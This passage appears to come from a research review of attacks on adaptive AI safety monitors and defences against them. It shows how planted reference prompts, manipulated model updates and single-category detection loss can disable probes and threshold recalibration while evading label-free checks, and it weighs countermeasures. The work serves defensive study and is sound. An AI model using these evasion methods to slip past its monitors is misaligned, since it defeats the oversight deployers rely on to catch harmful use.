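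Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a model had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the oracle revealed both the word and the model's goal. Oracles are harder to refit on raw traffic, because much of their training uses questions with known answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. An overseer would then learn little from the oracle that a text monitor couldn't provide.

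An older way to explain a direction in a model's activations is to search a collection of text for the passages that activate it most strongly. The result depends on the collection. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, mentions a 2021 study in which a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to represent one simple concept until the researchers tried another dataset. If the collection were live traffic, this method could be as easy to manipulate as a threshold. Someone who wrote 20 prompts that activated the direction more strongly than any others would fill a top-20 list, however much traffic there was.

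Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write examples that strongly activate a given direction, instead of searching for them. An overseer can check each example by running it through the monitored model, which isn't possible with a free-form description. The check confirms that the text activates the direction, but can't rule out that a very different text activates it more.

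Single neurons avoid the refitting problem because they are already part of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text without extra training, but the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons partly by looking at the passages that activated them most strongly, so the choice still depended on a collection of text.

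### Whether anyone refits them on live traffic

Anthropic has used its activation-to-text tool to audit at least two models before release, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also has a growing reason to monitor activations while models are in use. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Monitoring activations also has limits, because models can change some of their own activations when instructed to.

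The published training methods don't use live traffic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a fixed collection, about 95% of it similar to ordinary pretraining text and the rest from the post-training of earlier Claude models. The standard training data for activation oracles combines conversations, classification tasks and web text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends adding text that the monitored model produces, but this still isn't refitting on users' prompts.

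These methods describe how researchers built the tools, so a deployer might still refit one in production. But deployers have practical reasons to do so rarely. The main stage of training an explainer for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that their tools transferred well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. If that holds up, these explainers may need fewer updates than the probes in Duan's experiments.

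No one has also published a test of whether an adversary could poison one of these tools through its refitting data. The nearest evidence is a case where bad data harmed a tool without an adversary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that reads concepts from a model's middle layers using an average over many positions in text. Some positions were so noisy that they corrupted the average, and the new version works better mainly because it separates the activations into clusters and discards the bad ones.

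A monitor built on one of these tools could be vulnerable even if the tool never changes, because someone still has to decide how often a description must mention a problem before it counts as a warning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this when they used descriptions to measure whether Claude suspected that it was being tested. To estimate the rate of false alarms, they checked 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal coding work. The tool flagged two (4%), and both were conversations about designing tests. Three more such conversations among the 50 would have raised the apparent rate to 10%.

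## Whether a bad recalibration can be noticed without labels

Recalibration would be much safer if deployers could quickly tell when it had gone wrong, because they could restore the previous version of the monitor and an adversary would gain a few hours at most. If the damage stays hidden, it lasts until someone labels enough traffic to find it.

A deployer can measure a monitor's false-positive rate on stored harmless prompts, with no new labels. Measuring the true-positive rate requires labelled harmful prompts, and most of the manipulations described so far cause harm by lowering that rate. Without those labels, the deployer can notice the loss of detection only if it also changes something else they can measure.

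### Checks on stored harmless prompts

Shire and Kim compared several checks that a deployer could run after a model update. They tested the checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and probe layer, and counted a probe as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or at least halved. The probe was damaged in about two thirds of the combinations.

One check follows Duan's criteria and raises an alarm if AUROC has fallen by 0.05 or more, or is now below 0.70. It reuses old labelled prompts. A second check estimates the change in the false-positive rate from the scores of the stored harmless prompts. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and spread of those scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same quantities afterwards. If the scores follow a bell curve, the false-positive rate at threshold $T$ changes by a factor of

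$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose an update to the bell-curve probe, which has $T = 2.33$, $\mu_0 = 0$ and $\sigma_0 = 1$, raises the mean to 0.2 and the spread to 1.2. The threshold is now $(2.33-0.2)/1.2 = 1.775$ spreads above the mean, and 3.8% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. So $G$ is about 3.8 and the alarm goes off. If only the mean had changed, the rate would have risen to 1.7% and the alarm would not have gone off.

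| Check | What the deployer compares before and after | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | AUROC on old labelled prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | Mean and spread of harmless scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | Share of stored harmless prompts at or above $T$ | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Whole distribution of harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

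The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It catches the most damage but also flags nearly half of the undamaged probes. These false alarms occur because the test responds to changes anywhere in the distribution, while the false-positive rate depends only on the top. When the mean rises by 0.2 and nothing else changes, the gap is 0.08. With 1,000 scores in each sample, a gap of 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

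Counting flagged prompts directly works about as well as estimating the rate, and it doesn't assume a bell curve. But the estimate works better when the deployer has few stored prompts. With 200, it separated damaged from undamaged probes better than the count did.

The estimated-rate check did worse in some cases than its averages suggest. When Qwen2.5-7B was updated from its base version to its instruction-tuned one, the check missed about two thirds of the few damaged layers. When Shire and Kim deliberately shifted every score by a fixed amount, it caught 95% of the damaging shifts but cleared only 57% of the harmless ones. On their safety fine-tunes, it cleared 98.7% of undamaged layers, but this fell to 78.4% after they removed test prompts that had leaked into one of the training sets. They could not explain the drop.

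### What the checks would show after a poisoned reset

These figures measure how well the checks find damage from model updates. A corrupted recalibration is a different problem, so what follows is mostly inference.

Suppose an adversary has planted harmful prompts in the reference data used to reset a monitor's threshold. Measuring the false-positive rate on the same data can't reveal this, because the reset has just forced that rate to 1%. Measuring it on a second set of harmless prompts, which the adversary can't alter, is much more informative. If ten of the 1,000 reference prompts were planted, roughly none of 1,000 fresh harmless prompts would reach the new threshold, instead of about ten. That would almost never happen by chance with a working monitor. If nine were planted, about one fresh prompt would reach the threshold, which is nearly as suspicious.

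Five planted prompts would be harder to notice. About five fresh prompts would reach the threshold, and even a working monitor would flag five or fewer roughly 7% of the time. But five planted prompts lower detection only from 75% to 66%, so the attacks that would be missed by checking a second clean set are also the milder ones. For this check to work, the deployer has to treat an unusually low false-positive rate as a warning.

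Shire and Kim ran one test close to this. Their attacker planted harmful prompts chosen to keep the estimated rate on the contaminated reference data between half and double its old value. In the model pairs where they could make the comparison, this attacker lowered detection less than one who planted the same number of top-scoring prompts, though this did not hold for one pair under a second definition of the permitted range. The check therefore limits an attacker but does not stop them.

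In 22 of the 36 combinations tested, no such attacker was possible because the alarm was already going off on clean data. Deployers recalibrate because something has changed, so they expect an alarm at that moment and may learn little from it about whether anyone has tampered with the data.

Harmless prompts cannot reveal a bad recalibration if a model update raises the scores of harmless inputs but not harmful ones. In the earlier example, where harmless scores rise by 1, resetting the threshold restores the 1% false-positive rate on every harmless set that the update affects in the same way, but leaves detection at 37%. The AUROC rule would catch this case because its old labelled prompts include harmful ones, and AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.92. If the rise is 0.7, AUROC falls only to 0.95 and the rule does not trigger, although detection after the reset is 49%.

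### A loss of detection in one category

An adversary can evade the checks on harmless prompts by leaving their scores unchanged. Suppose a tenth of harmful prompts belong to one category, and an update lowers that category's scores by 2. The bell-curve probe now catches 9% of the prompts in that category instead of 75%. Harmless scores haven't moved, so $G$ is exactly 1, and resetting the threshold changes nothing. AUROC over all harmful prompts falls from 0.983 to 0.961, which is less than half the drop that would trigger the AUROC rule.

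Shire and Kim tested whether someone who controlled a model update could do this in practice. They produced 30 manipulated updates of one model with 7 billion parameters, covering three categories of harm, two strengths of attack and five runs of each. A run succeeded if four conditions held:

- Detection in the chosen category fell by at least ten percentage points, both at the old threshold and after a reset on clean stored prompts.
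- The model's output on harmless prompts stayed about as close to that of a clean update as two clean updates were to each other.
- Its score on a general science test stayed within the range of the clean updates.
- Neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check raised an alarm.

The stronger attack succeeded in three of five runs for one category and two of five for another. This refuted the researchers' prediction that no single attacker would get past both checks. In the second category, a third run failed only because the model missed the range on the science test by a few questions out of 2,376. The overall false-positive rate stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the clean update's in all 30 runs. The estimated-rate check raised an alarm in seven of those runs, so the attack was unreliable. But the producer of an update could run the same checks privately and release only a version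 that passed.

They then checked whether the successful attacks had left a trace in the harmless prompts. For each probe, only one or two of the 11,000 prompts had moved further than they would between two clean updates. Running the estimated-rate check separately on each fifth of the stored prompts didn't help, because it raised an alarm on all 603 clean comparisons.

A canary set did much better. Shire and Kim held back 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts for each of the three categories and measured how far detection of them fell. An alarm based on the largest of the three drops caught all eight of the stronger attacks that had lowered detection by at least ten points, including the three that had passed both of the other checks. It raised no false alarms on clean updates, but only because the researchers had set the alarm level to ensure that.

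This result probably overstates how well a canary set would work in practice. The set was designed after the attacks had been seen, and no attacker tried to get around it. An attacker who knew the secret prompts could leave their scores unchanged. The set also covered exactly the three categories under attack, whereas a deployer would have to guess which categories to include. Small sets give only a rough estimate of the size of a loss, since a ten-point drop in detection on a set of 47 prompts is a change of about five prompts. The estimated loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in five of nine cases.

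A canary set needs labels, but the deployer can collect them once and reuse them after each update, which takes less work than labelling live traffic.

### Estimating the error rate of a model that keeps changing

Checks on stored prompts suit a monitor that changes occasionally. For a classifier that adapts on every batch, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, propose a continuous alarm. They track the average error rate since deployment, $\bar R_t$, and compare it with the error rate $R_0$ on labelled data from before deployment. The rule is to raise an alarm when

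$$L_t > U + \epsilon,$$

where $L_t$ is a lower confidence limit for $\bar R_t$, $U$ is an upper confidence limit for $R_0$, and $\epsilon$ is the increase that the deployer will tolerate (five percentage points in most of their experiments). The limits are valid at all times simultaneously, so a deployer can look after every batch without increasing the risk of a false alarm. In the experiments, the chance of ever raising one was at most 20%.

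Since there are no labels after deployment, Schirmer and colleagues use the classifier's uncertainty instead, defined as one minus the probability of its favourite class. Let $\bar q_t$ be the average share of inputs so far whose uncertainty is above a cutoff, and let $c_0$ be the share of the original labelled data on which the classifier was uncertain but correct. Then, under an assumption described below,

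$$\bar R_t \ge \bar q_t - c_0.$$

Suppose the original error rate was 10% and $c_0$ is 6%. If the classifier is now uncertain about 30% of inputs, at least 24% of its answers should be wrong. This is well above the tolerated 15%, so the alarm goes off once there are enough data. Adaptation changes the classifier's overall confidence, so the deployer has to keep choosing a new cutoff by running the current version on about 1,000 of the old labelled examples. In most tests, 100 examples worked nearly as well.

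The true error rate differs from the bound by

$$\bar R_t - (\bar q_t - c_0) = (\text{confident and wrong}) + c_0 - (\text{uncertain but correct}),$$

where the two shares in brackets refer to the new inputs. The method assumes that this difference is never negative. It also assumes that the inputs arrive independently. Checking the first assumption takes labels from deployment, but it held in nearly all of the experiments with adapting classifiers.

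The alarm worked well on image classifiers under ordinary conditions. It went off within 25 batches on heavily corrupted photographs for every adaptation method tested, and did not go off on uncorrupted ones. It also detected a version of Tent that had collapsed to giving every image the same label. It could have missed this collapse, because it relies on the outputs of the failed classifier. When the classifier adapted only its last layer, the alarm missed severe shifts until Schirmer and colleagues replaced its uncertainty measure with a different one.

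Someone who manipulated the classifier could defeat the alarm without violating either assumption. Suppose that before the attack the classifier was uncertain about 12% of inputs and wrong on half of those, and was confident but wrong on another 4%. If an attack makes it confidently wrong on a further 20%, the error rate rises from 10% to 30%. The share of uncertain inputs is still 12%, so the bound stays at 6% and no alarm goes off. The guarantee still holds, because it limits only false alarms. This case is plausible, since Su and colleagues built one of their attacks from such inputs. Choosing a new cutoff would help if the classifier had become overconfident about everything, but probably not if the errors were limited to a kind of input missing from the old labelled data.

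An adversary could also cause false alarms by sending many inputs that the classifier labels correctly but with low confidence. This violates the first assumption, and a deployer who sees too many false alarms may start to ignore alarms altogether.

Because harmful prompts are rare, even a simple attack can also disable a safety monitor while lowering its overall error rate. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the bell-curve monitor gets 1.24% of prompts wrong, mostly through false alarms. After someone plants ten prompts in its reference data, it flags almost nothing and gets 0.99% wrong. To use this method, a deployer would have to track errors on harmful prompts alone, and would need some way to recognise those prompts without labels.

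### Watching live traffic against a frozen reference

A deployer can instead look for changes in the traffic. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare a safety classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference set of earlier scores. The reference set stays fixed, which Leong considers critical for the validity of the tests. If new scores were added to it, a slow shift would change both sets, and the difference between them might never become large.

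The main experiment used four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each of the 800 streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of the new kind. The alarm eventually went off in every stream, and Leong counted 86.8% as proper detections. In the rest, the alarm came before the shift or also went off on a matching stream with no shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 40 prompts, ranging from about 24 to 94 across classifiers and kinds of shift.

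These delays are short, but the shifts were large and sudden, with mostly harmful prompts replacing harmless ones. Gradual or partial changes were much harder to detect. In a simulation, the test caught the change in 80% of streams only when new prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. Two other standard tests, which add up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate when new prompts made up 4% of traffic, after about 900 prompts.

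Even 4% is more than the 1% or 2% of traffic that an adversary needs to ruin a threshold reset or quantile transfer. If a share $\rho$ of traffic comes from an adversary, the gap between the old and new distributions can't exceed $\rho$, whatever the prompts are. When a single test compares 100 scores with 100 others, the gap must be about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level, so a gap of 0.02 is too small to distinguish from noise. A test that looked only at the highest scores would be more likely to detect the change.

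A test on a classifier's scores can also miss prompts written to fool that classifier. Leong used 22 harmful prompts that attackers had altered so that one classifier scored them as safe. The test on that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 trials, because the altered prompts mostly had the same scores as harmless ones and the distribution hardly moved.

Testing against a frozen reference can produce false alarms. On harmless streams of 500 prompts, the test raised a false alarm between 2.0% and 9.5% of the time, depending on the classifier. A service that ran the test on all of its million daily prompts could expect very roughly 40 to 190 false alarms a day. For one classifier, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic included a wider mix, such as creative writing and long conversations. Leong found that the deployer has to calibrate the test on representative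 traffic to avoid this.

The recalibration that follows an alarm can also fail without anyone noticing. In Leong's system, recalibration is meant to give more weight to stored examples that resemble the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, it gave every stored example the same weight, so it had almost no effect, and the system produced no error message.

### When the check itself recalibrates

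In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) take the opposite approach and update the reference after each confirmed problem. Their system puts two probes on a safety classifier's internal activations, one to estimate the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong and one to do the same for an "unsafe" verdict. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong and counts how often the estimated chance of error is high. An alarm goes off if those counts stay above their level in normal traffic. This has an advantage over monitoring the share of traffic that the classifier blocks, because harmful content that slips through doesn't change that share.

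The alarm works without labels, but repairing the probes requires them. After an alarm, people or a language model label a sample of recent traffic, the system refits the probes, and a separate labelled sample is used to check whether the new version is good enough. In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, this worked within the labelling budget, typically using 600 labels.

To measure the delay, Sandoval and Topcu slowly added a new category of harm to the traffic of Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier. The category's share rose from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm, which reads the classifier's activations, went off in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. By then about 7,300 items had arrived since the increase began, about 420 of them in the new category. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's own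 scores detected the new category in all 100 runs too, only slightly later (at 13.4%) and with no false alarms in 90 clean runs.

In the most relevant experiment, Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of several campaigns each. After each repair, the system added the campaign's content to its reference for normal traffic, at the share it had reached when the alarm went off, and recalibrated the alarm. In two sequences, one campaign (the fourth in one and the fifth in the other) never set off the alarm, because the reference already contained so much similar material that the counts didn't rise. Without an alarm, nothing was labelled, so nobody could tell whether those campaigns had done any harm.

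This experiment had no adversary, but one could aim for the same result by running a series of campaigns that the deployer detects and repairs, and saving the one that matters for last. This would take a lot of traffic, since more than half of the reference was attack material by the end of the longest sequence. A deployer could prevent this strategy from working by keeping confirmed attacks out of the reference, but the alarm would keep going off for as long as those attacks continued.

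## Safeguards that limit what new data can change

A deployer can let a monitor adapt, rather than freezing it, and still limit how much untrusted data can change it. Shire and Kim take roughly this view. They recommend resetting the threshold, but only on prompts that no attacker can write to. Some safeguards change the calculation itself, and others control which data go into it or who approves the result.

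### Medians instead of means

Five extreme images in the earlier batch of 200 moved the mean of a feature by 0.25 standard deviations, but they would move the median by only about 0.03. The median depends on the order of the values, so five extra values at the top shift it by two or three places, however extreme they are. Park and colleagues prove that the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half of the inputs are malicious.

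Their method, median batch normalisation (MedBN), replaces the batch mean and variance with

$$\eta = \mathrm{median}(x_1,\dots,x_n), \qquad \rho^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-\eta)^2.$$

They tested it against Wu and colleagues' attack on classifiers that adapt only their normalisation.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Attack success: mean | Attack success: median | Error without attack: mean | Error without attack: median |
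|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

MedBN gave a lot of protection for a small loss of accuracy, but it did less well against attacks meant to cause errors on every image. On CIFAR-10-C, such an attack raised the error to 31.0% with means and 22.3% with medians.

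The formula for $\rho$ still averages squared deviations, so extreme inputs can inflate the spread. In the batch example, the spread rises to 1.86, about the same as with ordinary normalisation. MedBN would therefore barely help the bell-curve probe. Five extreme activations cut that probe's detection from 75% to 6%, and with MedBN's formulas they would cut it to 9%.

A deployer could also compute the spread as the median distance from the median. The spread would then rise only to 1.03, and the probe would still catch about 72% of harmful prompts. Park and colleagues tried this on an image classifier and found that it defended well but made the classifier much less accurate. A probe might lose less accuracy because it has no later layers to disturb, but a deployer would have to test that.

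Medians can't directly protect a threshold re-set, because a 1% threshold depends on the highest scores rather than the middle ones. A deployer could instead calculate the threshold from the median and the median-based spread, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Ten planted prompts among 1,000 would then lower detection to about 74%, rather than to 1% as with the ordinary re-set. But in eight of Shire and Kim's nine first-phase cases, the score that 1% of harmless prompts exceeded was higher than a bell curve would predict, so a threshold calculated this way would usually cause too many false alarms.

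### Keeping part of the original

Wu and colleagues tried two countermeasures to their own attack. The first blends the new normalisation statistics with the original ones, as Schneider and colleagues did for small batches, and gives the original statistics, which the attacker can't change, a fixed weight $\tau$. On ImageNet-C, where adaptation had raised accuracy by more than 12 points, values of $\tau$ up to 0.6 barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply above about 0.7, as the classifier came closer to not adapting at all. The second countermeasure uses only the original statistics in the last few layers, where the attack caused most of its distortion. With 10% malicious images, the two together lowered the attack's success rate by about 50 percentage points, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

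The other countermeasure starts from a classifier already trained to resist altered images. This lowered the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points when eight images in a batch of 200 were malicious, but with 32 malicious images the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that neither countermeasure fully solves the problem, because an attacker can add more images. They also note that $\tau$ is hard to choose without labelled data from the new conditions.

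Blending reduces the effects of malicious data and legitimate corrections by the same proportion. With $\tau = 0.6$, the five extreme activations would lower the bell-curve probe's detection rate to 36%, compared with 6% without blending. But if a model update raised every score by 1, the threshold would rise by only 0.4, and the probe would flag about 4% of harmless prompts instead of 1%.

Combining safeguards worked better than using one. In tests by Park and colleagues on ImageNet-C, 32% of attacks succeeded against a version of Wu and colleagues' blend, and adding MedBN lowered this to 1%.

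### Several views of the same input

In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) present SAFER, a method that makes four copies of each input image with random changes such as added noise or rotation. Every copy goes through at least one smoothing step, which weakens the fine pixel patterns that attacks rely on. SAFER compares the features of the original and the four copies, discards the version that agrees least with the others, and averages the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree. The classifier then adapts to this average.

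The table shows Tent's average accuracy on a collection of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. The attacker prepared the malicious images on a separate model, without access to the deployed one.

| Version | No attack | Half of images altered | All images altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent alone | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

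Ordinary JPEG compression provided most of the gain with much less computation. SAFER takes roughly five times as much computation as Tent alone, and when there was no attack, it lowered accuracy by about five points on some images from another collection.

These figures also include accuracy on the altered images, so they don't show how well SAFER protects other users' inputs. In the same experiments, MedBN gave no consistent protection. With every painting altered, Tent's accuracy was 5.0% alone and 4.6% with MedBN. The theory predicts this, because a median is reliable only while most inputs are unaltered.

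A text monitor could similarly score several paraphrases of each prompt. However, a harmful prompt stays harmful when paraphrased, so this wouldn't stop an attacker from planting plainly worded harmful prompts in the reference data.

### Attackers who know the defence

SAFER lost most of its protection when the attacker designed images to work against its random changes. On the paintings, this attack lowered accuracy from about 80% to between 13% and 18%, and a more thorough version lowered it to 6% or 7%. Koziak and Guo report this as a negative result and limit their claims to attackers who prepare images on another model.

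The evidence for MedBN is better because the attacker in the main experiments knew about the defence. Park and colleagues also tried an attack that kept the median of the malicious images close to that of the ordinary ones. It succeeded 7.5% of the time against Tent with MedBN, compared with 18.4% for the main attack. This second attack is a weak test of the defence, since an attacker who knew both would use the more successful one. A better attack may also exist.

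Deployers can also filter out suspicious inputs before a model adapts to them, but attackers can sometimes get around the filter. When 20% of a batch was malicious, two filters that discard uncertain inputs left batches that were still at least 15% malicious. Park and colleagues say this happened because the classifier was usually confident about the malicious images. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter for poisoned image–text training data against attackers who know how it works. For two kinds of attack, altering the images to get past the filter reduced success rates to below 10%, even when there was no filter. A third kind became harder to detect and stayed effective.

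### Caps and resets

A cap limits how much a recalibration can change the monitor. Suppose the bell-curve threshold may rise by at most 0.2 per recalibration. Ten planted prompts in the reference data then raise it from 2.33 to 2.53 instead of 5.33, and detection falls to 68% instead of 1%. But if nobody removes the planted prompts, the threshold rises by another 0.2 each time and reaches 5.33 after 15 recalibrations.

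To prevent this, the deployer can limit the total change since the last version that a person approved. With a limit of 0.5, the probe would still catch about 57% of harmful prompts, however many times it recalibrated. But the same limit would block half of the correction for a model update that raised every score by 1, leaving a false-positive rate of about 3.4%. The largest rise in false positives that Shire and Kim measured corresponds to a shift of about 1.3 in this example. It would therefore make sense to set a tight limit for ordinary weeks and a looser one for planned model updates, which a person reviews.

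A moving average puts a soft cap on how much each new batch can change. Park and colleagues tested a classifier that took 20% of its normalisation statistics from the current batch and 80% from the running average. On CIFAR-10-C, targeted attacks on it succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier that used only the current batch. When the attacker tried to cause errors on every image, the averaging classifier got 21.7% wrong after an attack on one batch and 28.8% wrong when every batch contained malicious images. The error rate of the classifier without a running average also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%, so accumulated damage explains only part of the averaging classifier's increase.

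Periodic resets return the monitor to an earlier version on a schedule, so damage can't accumulate for longer than the interval between resets. Press and colleagues proposed this for image classifiers under the name RDumb, and it did as well as or better than the more elaborate methods they compared it with. It has three limitations for a safety monitor:

- A reset also discards whatever the monitor had legitimately learned about new attacks.
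- After a model update, the original version of a probe may no longer work, so the deployer has to reset to a version approved for the current model.
- A reset can bring back a vulnerable starting period, like the one that Cong and colleagues exploited with ten images. An attacker who knew the schedule could then repeat the attack after every reset.

### Whose data count

Recalibrating on stored reference prompts prevents outside users from manipulating the process, but insiders and data suppliers still could. The deployer can detect later edits by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of the file separately. The fingerprint won't help detect prompts that a supplier planted before the deployer stored the file, but reading a few of the prompts might. With 1,000 stored prompts, staff who read the 20 highest-scoring ones after each update would see every planted prompt that affected a 1% threshold.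 They wouldn't recognize a planted prompt, though, if it was harmless and someone had chosen it for its unusually high score.

The main problem with stored prompts is that they may not resemble what current users send. Shire and Kim say that the prompts must come from the population for which the deployer set the threshold, and cite a concurrent study in which prompts from another population left the false-positive rate off target. In their own tests, updating Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised the false-positive rate by a factor of only 1.17 on their main dataset, but by 2.18 on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound harmful. A deployer whose stored prompts resembled the main dataset would have seen little reason to recalibrate, even if many users were asking questions like those in XSTest.

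Live traffic is more representative, but the deployer has to limit how much of it one person can supply. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) studies a defence against attackers who know all the data and the model but can alter at most $T$ of the examples used for adaptation. A guarantee that depends on such a limit is useful only if the deployer can enforce it.

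One way to do so is to use at most one prompt from each account. In the earlier example of a service with a million prompts a day, an attacker needed about 20,000 prompts to make up 2% of the sample, and could send them all from one account. If 100,000 accounts are active and the deployer samples accounts instead of prompts, the attacker needs about 2,040 accounts, and sending more prompts from each one doesn't help.

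Sampling by account only hinders an attacker if accounts are hard to get. If anyone can open one with a new email address, a script can create thousands. Requiring a payment card or a verified phone number makes each account more expensive, and the deployer can also leave new accounts out of the sample for a few weeks. But identity checks reduce privacy and exclude some legitimate users, and an attacker can buy stolen accounts. Sampling by account also gives less weight to heavy users. If a few business customers send most of the prompts, the threshold may be right for the average account but wrong for most of the traffic.

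### Comparing, approving and undoing changes

A deployer can run a frozen monitor beside the adaptive one. If the adaptive monitor retrains its weights, the deployer can act on any prompt that either monitor flags. Prompts that the frozen monitor catches then stay caught, however the adaptive one changes. If each monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is at most 2%.

Acting on whatever either version flags doesn't work for a monitor that changes only its threshold. It has the same effect as using the lower of the two thresholds, so recalibration could never fix a rise in false alarms.

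The frozen version is still useful for comparison. Suppose five planted prompts raise the bell-curve threshold from 2.33 to 2.57. Among 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, about 58 reach the old threshold but not the new one, and eight or nine of these are harmful. Staff can read those 58 prompts in about an hour, and would learn much more about the change from them than from a random sample.

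A frozen probe can't protect against the producer of a model update, because it reads the activations that the producer controls. A deployer who suspects the producer needs a check that doesn't depend on the new weights. The deployer can run the old model and its old probe on a sample of prompts, which takes extra computation, or use a monitor that reads only the text.

Human approval, which Sangfor requires before its system learns a new threat, lets a reviewer ask why the monitor needs to change. It works best if the reviewer sees the prompts whose classification would change, because an attack like Nguyen and Nguyen's hardly affects the overall rates. But approval takes time, so a deployer who recalibrates every day would probably have to reserve it for larger changes.

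To undo a bad recalibration, the deployer needs a copy of each version's weights, threshold and normalisation, and of the data behind them. If the planted prompts stay in the store or the training set, the next recalibration repeats the damage. A rollback also doesn't identify harmful prompts that got through in the meantime. To find those, the deployer has to keep the traffic and score it again, which means storing users' conversations for longer.

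### An illustrative decision

This example applies several of these rules to the bell-curve probe, using invented limits. The deployer re-sets the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts, then tests the new threshold on 1,000 other harmless prompts and a canary set of 100 labelled harmful ones. The deployer measures every change against the last version a person approved.

| Check | Limit | Model update adds 1 to every score | Nine planted prompts | Five planted prompts |
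|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in threshold | At most 0.3 without human approval | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Other harmless prompts flagged | 4 to 20 | about 10 | about 1 | about 5 |
| Canary prompts caught (75 before) | At least 65 | 75 | 47 | 66 |
| Decision | | Staff approve it | Staff refuse it | Automatic acceptance |

After the model update, the proposed threshold is outside the limit, so staff review it. They approve it because the model changed that day and the other checks are normal. Staff also review the recalibration with nine planted prompts, but no model update explains it and it fails both other checks. They refuse it, keep the old threshold and compare the stored file with its fingerprint.

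The recalibration with five planted prompts passes, so the rules allow detection to fall from 75% to 66%. Because the limits are measured against the last approved version, an attacker who later adds four more prompts gets the same result as one who planted nine at once. Stricter limits would catch smaller attacks but also block more legitimate changes. Even with the limits in the table, about 7% of sound recalibrations would by chance fail the check on other harmless prompts.

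The rules would also miss the earlier attack on a single category unless the deployer checked each category separately, because that attack would lower the canary total only from 75 to about 68.
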